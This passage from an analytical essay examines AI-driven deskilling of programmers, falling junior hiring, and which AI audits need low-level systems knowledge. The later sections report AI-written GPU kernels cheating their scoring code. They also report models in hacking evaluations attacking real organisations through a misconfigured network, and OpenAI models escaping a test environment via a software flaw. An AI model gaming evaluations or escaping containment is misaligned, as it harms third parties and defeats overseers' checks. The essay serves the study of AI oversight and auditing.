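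### Losing a skill one already has

None of these programming trials measures atrophy. That would require testing how well experienced programmers debug without AI, before and after months of working with it. The closest evidence comes from occupations where automation arrived earlier or where someone happened to be keeping records.

#### Doctors, accountants and pilots

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

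*Brainrot* (2026), which argues that people overlook deskilling as a risk of AI, treats this drop as evidence that exposure to AI reduced the doctors' ability. But another of the study's figures supports Gan and Gan's caution that changes in effort or in the mix of patients could explain it. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, which is also below the earlier figure. A loss of unaided skill alone should not have lowered the rate in those examinations. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

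Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a company that stopped using software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The accountants then found they no longer knew how to do parts of the work. They had not noticed the loss while the software was running, and they recovered by relearning the tasks. The study covers only one company and relies on people's accounts of what happened. Still, it is a clearer case of lost knowledge than the colonoscopies, because the accountants could not do the work even when they tried.

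The study of pilots is the most useful for thinking about debugging because it separates manual skill from thinking. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was a little rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Debugging consists almost entirely of tasks like these. However, the study did not test the same pilots before they flew automated aircraft, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost.

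The pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying seemed to keep more of these skills. If this also applies to programmers, an engineer who follows an agent's work closely may keep more debugging skill than one who waits for the agent to finish.

#### What programmers have stopped doing

Skills atrophy only if they go unused, and there is some evidence that programmers practice debugging less when they work with AI. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate how often they did various tasks with and without AI. With AI, they reported using a debugger less often. A debugger is a tool that runs a program one line at a time so that the programmer can see where it goes wrong. They also reported that they less often searched documentation, talked with colleagues about technical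 problems, and broke problems into parts. The differences were larger among people with at least five years of experience.

But the same people reported only small differences in how much they wrote and fixed code. Mali and colleagues also cite research from before AI assistants that found programmers used debuggers less than one might expect, so some may have had little habit of using them to lose. Engineers quoted in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said that troubleshooting had become faster and that they now spent their time reading code and directing the AI. Reading unfamiliar code is a large part of debugging, so an engineer who does it attentively could improve at that part with practice while getting worse at forming and testing hypotheses.

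People might not notice such a change in themselves. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a warning by Joyner and colleagues that AI assistants may impair thinking skills in ways that users cannot detect, as happened to the accountants. Balepur and colleagues' students did realise that they understood their code less well, but people can probably notice that they don't know a particular program more easily than that they have become slower at finding faults in general.

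### From a one-hour quiz to an audit

The experiments support premise 3 best for people who are learning something new, have an AI do most of the work, and are trying to finish quickly. For experienced engineers, the premise is still a reasonable guess based on other occupations. Even the evidence about learners is not enough to draw definite conclusions about auditing AI.

Most of the programming trials were very short. The relevant skills take years to develop, and a gap that appears in an hour could grow with each task or close the first time someone has to work without AI. The results so far don't show which is more likely. Bergh and Vassar's gap lasted two days, and no trial of this kind has followed working engineers for a year. Such a trial would be hard to run because few professionals would give up AI for that long. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people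 who had agreed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about a quarter did so despite a warning. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly to avoid this problem.

The models used in these trials, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, are also much weaker than current agents, which often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because even thinking about what to ask the assistant seems to have taught people something. This is plausible and consistent with the trial that used an agent. Better agents also make fewer of the simple mistakes that beginners could practise on, so the remaining faults are likely to be harder.

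None of the trials tested a fault in a lower layer. Learning Trio comes closest, because it requires some idea of how a program divides its time among tasks, but the library's documentation covered everything people needed to know. By contrast, the slow program that adds up a table by columns contains no incorrect line, and nobody can suspect the cache without knowing that processors have caches. If expert debuggers rely mainly on specific knowledge, as seems likely, an experiment on web pages gives little indication of how fast engineers would lose the ability to find a fault in a GPU kernel. They might lose it more slowly, because specialists in the lower layers have more experience to fall back on, or faster, because most engineers meet such faults so rarely that handing even a few to AI would remove most of their practice.

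One could also object that unaided skill is the wrong thing to measure. If engineers will always have AI, an exam that bars it measures a skill they will seldom need. In Maier and colleagues' study, students who learned with AI did far better when they could also use it in the exam. For ordinary engineering, the objection seems right most of the time, because someone who can find a fault in ten minutes with an agent has little reason to care that it would take two hours without one.

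Auditing is different because the AI helping the auditor may be the one being audited, or may make similar mistakes. The auditor's own skill matters for the faults that the AI misses or explains wrongly. To measure that skill, researchers could give people a capable assistant and a program with a fault that the assistant misdiagnoses, then count how many reject the diagnosis and find the real cause. They could compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it. Vessey's novices clung to their own early guesses even when the evidence pointed elsewhere. This suggests that people like them would struggle with the test, because an assistant can supply a confident early guess within seconds.

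## Are new experts still being trained?

The learning experiments tested people who had already been given a programming task. Most engineers get their tasks from an employer, so the supply of future experts also depends on how many beginners get hired and what work they are given.

### Why companies trained beginners

Companies mostly hire beginners to do simple work, such as fixing small bugs or writing tests. A senior engineer answers their questions and corrects their code. After some years, the beginners have seen enough faults to know where to look, and they move on to harder problems. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) describe this career ladder in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They give debugging as an example of the routine but mentally demanding tasks at the bottom of the ladder, and they expect AI to affect such tasks especially strongly.

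As a hypothetical example, suppose a beginner costs a company $120,000 in the first year, including the senior engineer's time, and does routine work worth $100,000. The company is paying $20,000 for the chance of having a good engineer later. If an AI tool can do the same work for $10,000, the beginner's work is worth only $10,000, and that chance costs $110,000. The beginner may also leave once trained, so each company has a reason to let its competitors do the training.

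AI could also make companies want more beginners, because a beginner with an AI tool might produce far more than $100,000 worth of work.

### Young workers in the payroll data

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and since extended to June 2026. The study uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do.

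Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups. It rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Had the exposed occupations kept pace, they would have had 1.10 times as many young employees as at the start, but they had 0.89 times as many:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

That is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them, so the gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people.

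The 19 percent figure is better for judging whether something unusual has happened to exposed occupations, but the plain fall of 11 percent matters more for the supply of experts. In the earlier stock-and-flow model, a lasting 11 percent cut in the number of beginners would eventually reduce 10,000 experts to 8,900, though the number of experts would not change for the first eight years.

Neither figure is specific to engineers. The exposed occupations include receptionists and bookkeepers as well as software developers, and the result hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations. They do name software development as one of the fields where young people's employment has fallen.

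They also compared occupations by how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude carry out tasks for them. The main analysis showed no similar fall where people mostly used it to learn or to improve their own work, though the pattern is less clear in later usage data. The learning experiments found a similar difference between people who handed over the work and people who asked questions.

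In another of their comparisons, employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which is gained through practice, while employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on written-down knowledge. The second pattern largely disappears once they account for how many workers have degrees. But if both patterns are real, employers increasingly want people with long experience and are hiring fewer of the people who would acquire it.

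### Firms that brought in AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms instead of occupations. They use LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms between 2015 and 2025. They count a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for at least one person to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms did.

Junior employment followed a similar path at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters by about 9 percent relative to the other firms within six quarters, while the trend in senior employment did not change. Hosseini and Lichtinger get a similar result when they compare juniors with seniors at the same firm, which rules out explanations that would affect all of a firm's staff equally.

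Again the cause was mostly less hiring. Judging by the comparison, adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than they otherwise would have. The paper calls this a drop of roughly 80 percent, but it seems to divide by the average for all the firms in the data, 5.06 hires. Adopters are much larger than other firms and presumably hired many more juniors to begin with, so their percentage drop was probably a good deal smaller.

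The job advertisements give some idea of how the work itself changed. Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model match a representative sample of the advertisements to a standard list of tasks. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' advertisements for juniors, but not for seniors, compared with other firms' advertisements. The estimate for juniors alone is only weakly significant.

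Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that tasks once listed mainly in senior job advertisements had begun appearing in junior ones. That shift would be expected if juniors who no longer have to do routine work were starting on harder problems sooner, as some people hope. Promotions of juniors became only slightly more common, by 0.033 percentage points a quarter, from an average of 0.82 percent.

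The fall in hiring began in early 2023, which is odd because AI tools could do little without supervision then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, since not hiring someone is easier than dismissing them later. If firms expected too much of AI, hiring may recover, but the people they did not hire in the meantime would still be missing from the senior ranks a decade later, unless they trained elsewhere.

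### What else could explain the fall in hiring

Other changes affected the American job market at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A tax change in 2022 stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately. Remote work may also have made beginners harder to train, and it makes sending work abroad easier.

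Rising interest rates are the best-supported rival explanation. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an overview from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the first rate rises but before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates only reduces this gap to 17.8 points. However, the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against this explanation. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that AI adopters had not cut junior jobs more than other firms after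 earlier surprise rate rises.

The pandemic boom explains part of the fall. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, which leaves them about 17 points below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the tax change and a slump in technology hiring don't explain the gap, because it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. This is a good argument about young workers in general but a weak one about engineers, because even if young bookkeepers are losing work to AI, companies could be hiring fewer young programmers because of taxes or past over-hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger account for trends in each sector, but their sectors are so broad that software publishers and newspapers are in the same one.

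Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Lambert and Schindler that found a much weaker link after accounting for remote work. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own data, the link mostly remains. It also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, which offshoring cannot easily explain.

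The gap changes most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, shrinking from 17.9 points to 9.1. Pandemic schooling may have left new graduates less prepared, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be best at what people learn at university, in which case accounting for education hides some of that effect.

ADP's clients may also be atypical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps were nearly the same, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, half of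 all software developers work in computer systems design, finance and insurance, or software publishing, which belong to those sectors. The payroll data may therefore represent engineers' industries better than the whole economy.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also concede that, after they improved their data processing, the estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. They say this raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused.

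Several studies find no clear effect of AI on jobs. SIEPR reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. It also cites a large Danish study that found no effect on employment, hours or earnings, and an American study in which firms that adopted AI grew by 10 percent in two years. In mid-2026, advertisements for software developers were growing faster than those for other jobs.

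Most of these results concern workers of all ages. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so their employment can fall sharply without changing the total much. The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. SIEPR thinks other factors plausibly explain the decline around 2022, and that AI is a more plausible cause from 2024, when models were better and more firms used them. That seems about right, and it would make AI a likely contributor to the shortage of junior jobs, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

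### Why forecasts for developers and programmers differ

Official forecasts differ by occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers to grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 1,905,400 to 2,090,800. But in *Computer Programmers*, it forecasts that the number of programmers will fall by 6 percent between 2024 and 2034.

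Those forecasts come from different years, and the first includes testers. A fairer comparison uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), which projects 15.8 percent growth for developers alone over the same period as the programmers' figure.

| Occupation | Forecast period | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
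| Software developers | 2024–34 | about 1,694,000 | about 1,962,000 | +15.8% |
| Software developers | 2025–35 | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | +10% |
| Quality assurance analysts and testers | 2025–35 | 187,600 | 198,200 | +6% |
| Computer programmers | 2024–34 | 121,200 | 113,900 | −6% |

(The job numbers in the first row follow from the bureau's percentage and its forecast of 267,700 extra jobs.)

The bureau defines developers as the people who work out what users need and design the software, and programmers as those who turn designs into code, test it and fix faulty lines. The bureau expects companies to automate repetitive programming with AI and give some of the more skilled programming to developers. It also expects the number of developers to grow because more products will contain software, including AI, and companies will spend more on security.

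So part of the decline in programmers is work moving to people with another job title, as with network administrators. The two jobs also overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) found from people's descriptions of their own jobs that software developers do a great deal of coding. But programmers' duties are close to the work that beginners used to learn from, and the bureau says that some programmers become developers as they gain experience. If many developers start this way, their growing occupation is losing one of its sources of recruits.

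The newer forecast for developers is also lower. The earlier one implied about 1.96 million developers in 2034, whereas the newer one gives 1.89 million for 2035.

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, used a monthly household survey to count people in occupations that involve a lot of programming, including developers, programmers and network administrators. This group grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT was released and by about 1 percent a year afterwards.

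To check whether coders worked in industries that were slowing down, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. Slower industry growth explained only part of the slowdown in coder numbers. Something specific to coders had cut their growth by about 3 percentage points a year. Crane and Soto do not claim to know that this was AI, and the number of coders was still rising.

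Cheaper programming could eventually create more jobs than it removes. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that this has happened before, when better tools made software cheaper, people wanted much more of it, and the number of developers went up. This is a reasonable argument about the total number of jobs, but it doesn't show that companies will fill the new ones with beginners. The occupation could grow by 10 percent while a smaller share of developers start in junior jobs, and none of these forecasts divides developers by age or seniority.

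### What happens to the experts' time

Beginners also need experts who have time for them. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines this in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant Copilot that supported only five languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared projects in those languages with projects in others, such as C and Java, from July 2020 to July 2022, using data on 2,755 projects and 1,699 contributors.

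In the study, core developers were the quarter of contributors who had submitted the most changes before Copilot. After Copilot was introduced, they reviewed 6.5 percent more proposed changes and submitted 19 percent fewer of their own. The least active contributors submitted 43.5 percent more changes. Across the projects, proposed changes needed 2.4 percent more rework after submission, which suggests that people were submitting slightly less finished code.

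Part of the 19 percent drop may have nothing to do with Copilot, because people who were unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next. Xu and colleagues' main equation does not separately account for a similar slowdown among core developers in the comparison languages. The rise in reviewing is harder to explain this way, because they chose the core group by how much code its members wrote, not by how much they reviewed.

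The assistant was also very primitive by current standards, and the researchers could not see who was using it. Today's agents can write whole features, so they could give reviewers much more work, though they can also do some of the reviewing. Xu and colleagues cite the case of cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over networks, which in January 2026 stopped paying for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers.

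Reviewing newcomers' work helps train them when they learn from the corrections. But if a contributor passes the reviewer's comments to an AI and sends back whatever it produces, the contributor may learn little from the time the expert spent. Maintainers of the Linux kernel can't be sure how much their many new contributors are learning from review, and most of those contributors will leave if they behave like earlier ones.

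### Mentoring and supervision at Anthropic

Training by colleagues can fade without anyone deciding to end it. When Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, many said they now took their questions to Claude first instead of to a colleague. One said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often," and others reported fewer chances to mentor or work together.

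A junior who gets a good answer in seconds benefits, and the senior avoids an interruption. But a colleague might also have noticed that the junior was asking the wrong question, or mentioned an undocumented failure from three years ago. Much tacit knowledge passes between people this way. Without the conversation, the senior also loses a chance to see what the junior does not understand.

The survey also suggests that engineers are working in more areas. They reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work, and estimated that 27 percent of that work would not have been done otherwise. Engineers who usually worked on servers built user interfaces, and one said they could now work on databases they "would've been scared to touch." A senior engineer thought the tools made juniors more productive and bolder in their choice of projects.

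One telling comment about the lower layers came from someone who admitted to not knowing Linux very well and said Claude did "a good job covering for my lack of experience." Before AI, an engineer in that position would have had to learn some Linux or ask someone who knew it. Now the engineer can do the work with Claude, and the employer may never find out about the gap in knowledge. This is probably fine for routine server problems, but less so if the same engineer later has to judge whether Claude's account of an operating-system fault is right.

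Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude among those Anthropic surveyed, with 55 percent using it for this every day. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, because they still wanted to check the results. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way," like something a very talented junior might suggest. Anthropic adds that only users with experience and judgement could see the problem.

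These are self-reports from people at a company that sells the tool, collected when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were its best models. The respondents may have become more willing to delegate since then.

### Nobody counts lower-layer experts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts people who write operating systems in the same occupation as people who write games. The payroll study uses similar occupational categories, and Hosseini and Lichtinger classify people by seniority. So none of these sources would separately show the disappearance of every young specialist in operating systems or GPU kernels since 2022, or a boom in such specialists at AI companies.

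The open-source study also provides little evidence about reviewing in the lower layers. Much lower-layer software, including most of the Linux kernel, is written in C, which the first version of Copilot did not officially support, so Xu and colleagues used C projects as part of their comparison group.

The loss could be either smaller or larger in the lower layers. Work there depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and employment has held up best for experienced people in occupations of that kind. But few people start as specialists. Network architects usually work as administrators first, and if many operating-system and GPU specialists likewise begin as ordinary programmers, a cut in ordinary junior hiring would reduce the number of lower-layer specialists some years later. To find out, researchers could follow engineers hired since 2022 and record how many take responsibility for a lower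 layer, and whether they can repair a fault in it without help.

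## Which parts of auditing AI need lower-layer knowledge

A shortage of lower-layer specialists weakens oversight only if auditors need what those specialists know. Premise 4, that auditors need this knowledge, holds for some audit questions but not others.

| Audit question | Where the answer lies | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model behave badly? | The model and the application | Designing tests and experiments, with little lower-layer knowledge |
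| Is the served model the tested one? | Serving software, compiler, chip | Statistics, and knowing how routing and compilation change output |
| Are results repeatable? | Serving software, GPU kernels | Computer arithmetic and batching |
| Is a reported speed-up or score real? | Scoring code, GPU kernels, memory | Reading GPU code and estimating what a chip can do |
| Is the running software what reviewers read? | Operating system, build tools | Tracing a program as it runs |
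| Did the hardware calculate correctly? | Chip | Designing tests for processors |
| Is the test environment sealed? | Network, operating system | Networking and security |

Outside evaluators mostly test a model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues found that these evaluators concentrate on what a model can do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deceiving people. An evaluator can do much of this by sending prompts and reading the answers.

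Reviewing a company's safety argument may need even less knowledge of the lower layers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and knowing how a GPU kernel works would hardly have helped it reach that conclusion.

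The other questions in the table are where premise 4 could be true, and there are real cases to test it on.

### Three bugs that made Claude worse

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had gotten worse, and some suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save money. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) rejects that explanation and attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude.

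One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 percent of requests at first. A routine change to how the company distributed requests among servers then made it far more common, with a peak of 16 percent according to InfoQ. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, dates the problem from 5 August to 4 September. Another bug, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

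The compiler bug was much harder to find. Before picking a token, the serving software narrows the choice to the most probable ones. The model calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the chip is better suited to 32-bit numbers, so the compiler kept extra digits in some steps and not in others. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012. If one step sets the cut-off at 0.4012 and another rounds the token's probability to 0.40 before comparing the two, the token falls below the cut-off and is dropped.

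In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers saw good tokens vanish and added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault. A fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

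Users noticed the decline before Anthropic understood it. The company's own evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside evaluator would probably have missed it too. When the routing bug affected 0.8 percent of requests, someone who sent 100 independent prompts had a 45 percent chance of never encountering it (0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). Even if they did encounter it, one slightly worse answer would not have stood out.

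Larger and more frequent tests of the model's outputs could have shown that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was a bug or a deliberate downgrade, which is what suspicious users wanted to know. To find out, an auditor would need to examine the routing and the compiled code, and understand them.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces similar complaints in 2026 to three changes in its coding product and related tools, not to the lower layers. One of the changes took more than a week to find. Anthropic could immediately rule out the systems that run the model as the cause, but its customers couldn't, because the two episodes looked much the same from outside.

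### Identical prompts, different answers

Auditors want a repeated test to give the same result. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, but evaluators can turn this off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers.

In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published an experiment in which they asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers, a figure that Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) also reports. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

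The differences start with rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may change too because the model continues from its own text.

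Zhang (2025) recalls in *Notes & Learnings* that many engineers already knew this. They usually added that the order varies because a graphics processor does many things at once and different parts may finish first on different runs. Zhang and his colleagues disagreed, observing that a typical run of a language model contains no additions that depend on which part finishes first (quoted in Willison, 2025).

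They attributed the differences between answers to batch size instead. A GPU kernel may divide up its sums differently depending on how many requests it is processing together, which depends on how many other people are using the service. When they rewrote the kernels to add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. The change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42 in one of their tests, while Morph puts the overhead at about 34 percent.

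This variation could easily mislead someone checking whether a company has swapped its model. The most common of the 80 different answers appeared 78 times, so two runs chosen at random would match less than 8 percent of the time, even though the model had not changed. An auditor who expected exact matches would accuse an honest company. A company that had changed its model could also blame the differences on batching.

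Anyone can notice that the answers vary, and a statistician can compare many answers from two services without knowing why they vary. But if a company says that its results can never be made repeatable, an auditor needs to know about GPU kernels to explain that they can be, with some loss of speed.

### A speed-up that was too good

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the kernels could run ten to a hundred times faster than ordinary code written with PyTorch, a popular AI programming library.

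People outside the company tried the code within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one of them measured a threefold slowdown, and that Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in the original code. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that another user examined individual GPU kernels and found that some had cheated the evaluation. In these cases the program could skip the work, and the scoring code would pick up a correct answer already in memory. Sakana apologised and said it had closed many of the loopholes.

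This case required less expertise than the compiler bug. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor and independent timing code could have discovered the slowdown. But finding out why the original score was wrong required understanding how a graphics processor reuses memory.

A specialist might have doubted the claim without running anything. Suppose a program adds two lists of a billion numbers, each taking up 4 bytes. It must read 8 billion bytes and write 4 billion. On a chip that can move 3 trillion bytes a second, this takes at least

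12 billion ÷ 3 trillion = 0.004 seconds

Suppose the existing code takes 0.008 seconds to do a step that cannot be done in less than 0.004 seconds. No rewrite of that step can make it more than twice as fast, so a reported hundredfold gain would mean that the timing was wrong or the program had not done the work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels, includes guidance on checking whether a claimed speed makes sense.

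The problem extends beyond GPU kernels. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that evaluators increasingly have to consider loopholes in automatically graded tests, because more capable models may have learned in training to exploit them. Many of these loopholes are in ordinary program code, where a careful reader who knows nothing about chips could find them.

### Half a second at login

The program a computer runs can differ from the source code, though reviewers who read the code usually assume that they match. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found a serious mismatch in xz, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include.

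Someone hid a backdoor in xz that could have given an attacker access to other people's servers. Most of the malicious code was in files disguised as test data. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that reviewing the project's public repository would not have revealed the problem, because the compromised code appeared only in the release packages.

Freund was measuring the speed of something else and noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time, according to TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor*. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund reports that a login attempt with a made-up username took 0.299 seconds before the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. A memory-checking tool had also been reporting odd errors. Freund recorded the instructions the processor executed with and without the backdoor active,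 found where the two recordings diverged, and examined that point with a debugger.

An ordinary test of the login system would have passed, because both versions correctly refused the made-up user. An automatic speed test might have flagged the delay, but most people would ignore an extra half second. Freund knew that a failed login should need very little work, and how to find out what the processor was doing instead. This wasn't specialist security knowledge. Freund wrote in the report, "I am *not* a security researcher, nor a reverse engineer."

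AI services run on the same kinds of operating systems and shared libraries, so an auditor who reads a laboratory's code has the same problem. Good record-keeping helps the auditor compare the running program with the reviewed source, but when the records may be false, somebody has to be able to examine the program as it runs.

### Processors that get sums wrong

Even a program that matches its source code can give a wrong result if the chip miscalculates. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores for every several thousand machines. A core is one of the units in a processor that can run a program on its own. The faulty cores kept running but made mistakes in particular calculations, sometimes only under certain conditions.

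One faulty core encrypted data incorrectly but could decrypt its own output, so a test on that machine succeeded while decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish. Engineers at Meta described a similar fault the same year, in which a core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A program that used the calculation to work out file sizes treated some files as empty, and data went missing.

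The engineers who ran applications could see that their results were wrong. To find the cause, someone had to suspect the processor, which most programmers never do, and then reduce a large application to the one calculation that failed.

Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so such errors are likely. In its 2023 technical report on the Gemini models, Google said it expected silent errors to affect training every week or two. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 and attributed six to silent data corruption. Google's engineers tracked down bad chips partly by repeating calculations and comparing the results, which works only if a healthy chip gives the same result twice.

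Checking for faulty chips probably isn't a priority for most audits. Training tolerates a good deal of noise, and companies have strong reasons to find bad chips themselves. But *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma et al., 2025) found that even small errors could leave a model with different weights, so an auditor who wants to confirm how a company trained a model can't ignore the hardware altogether. Usually the auditor would only need to ask how the company screens its chips and have someone who can judge the answer.

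### A test environment that was online

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the environments, had misunderstood each other.

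For months, nobody noticed that models had attacked real systems during test runs. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real system. The two affected organisations it reached had not detected anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a seventh such run, from January, among records that the first search had missed.

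Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of opening one of the six that showed the problem. Reading the prompts would have misled an auditor, because they said there was no internet access. Trying to reach an outside address from one of the test machines takes a minute, and Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before testing would have helped. Finding the problem required fairly basic knowledge of networks.

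However, it is much harder to confirm that an environment is sealed than that it is open, because one successful connection shows that it is open, while a failed one leaves many other routes to check. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which a simple connection test might well have missed. An auditor who wants to rule out that kind of escape needs a good security engineer, and even then can't be certain.

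The state of the network also affected what people concluded about the models' behaviour. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, which had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, after its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what one model, Claude Mythos 5, did unless that evidence was unambiguous.

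The people who designed these behavioural experiments needed little lower-layer knowledge, but they would have had no incident to study if nobody had established that the network was real. An auditor who believed the prompt would have recorded successful attacks on imaginary companies.

### Are these cases a fair sample?

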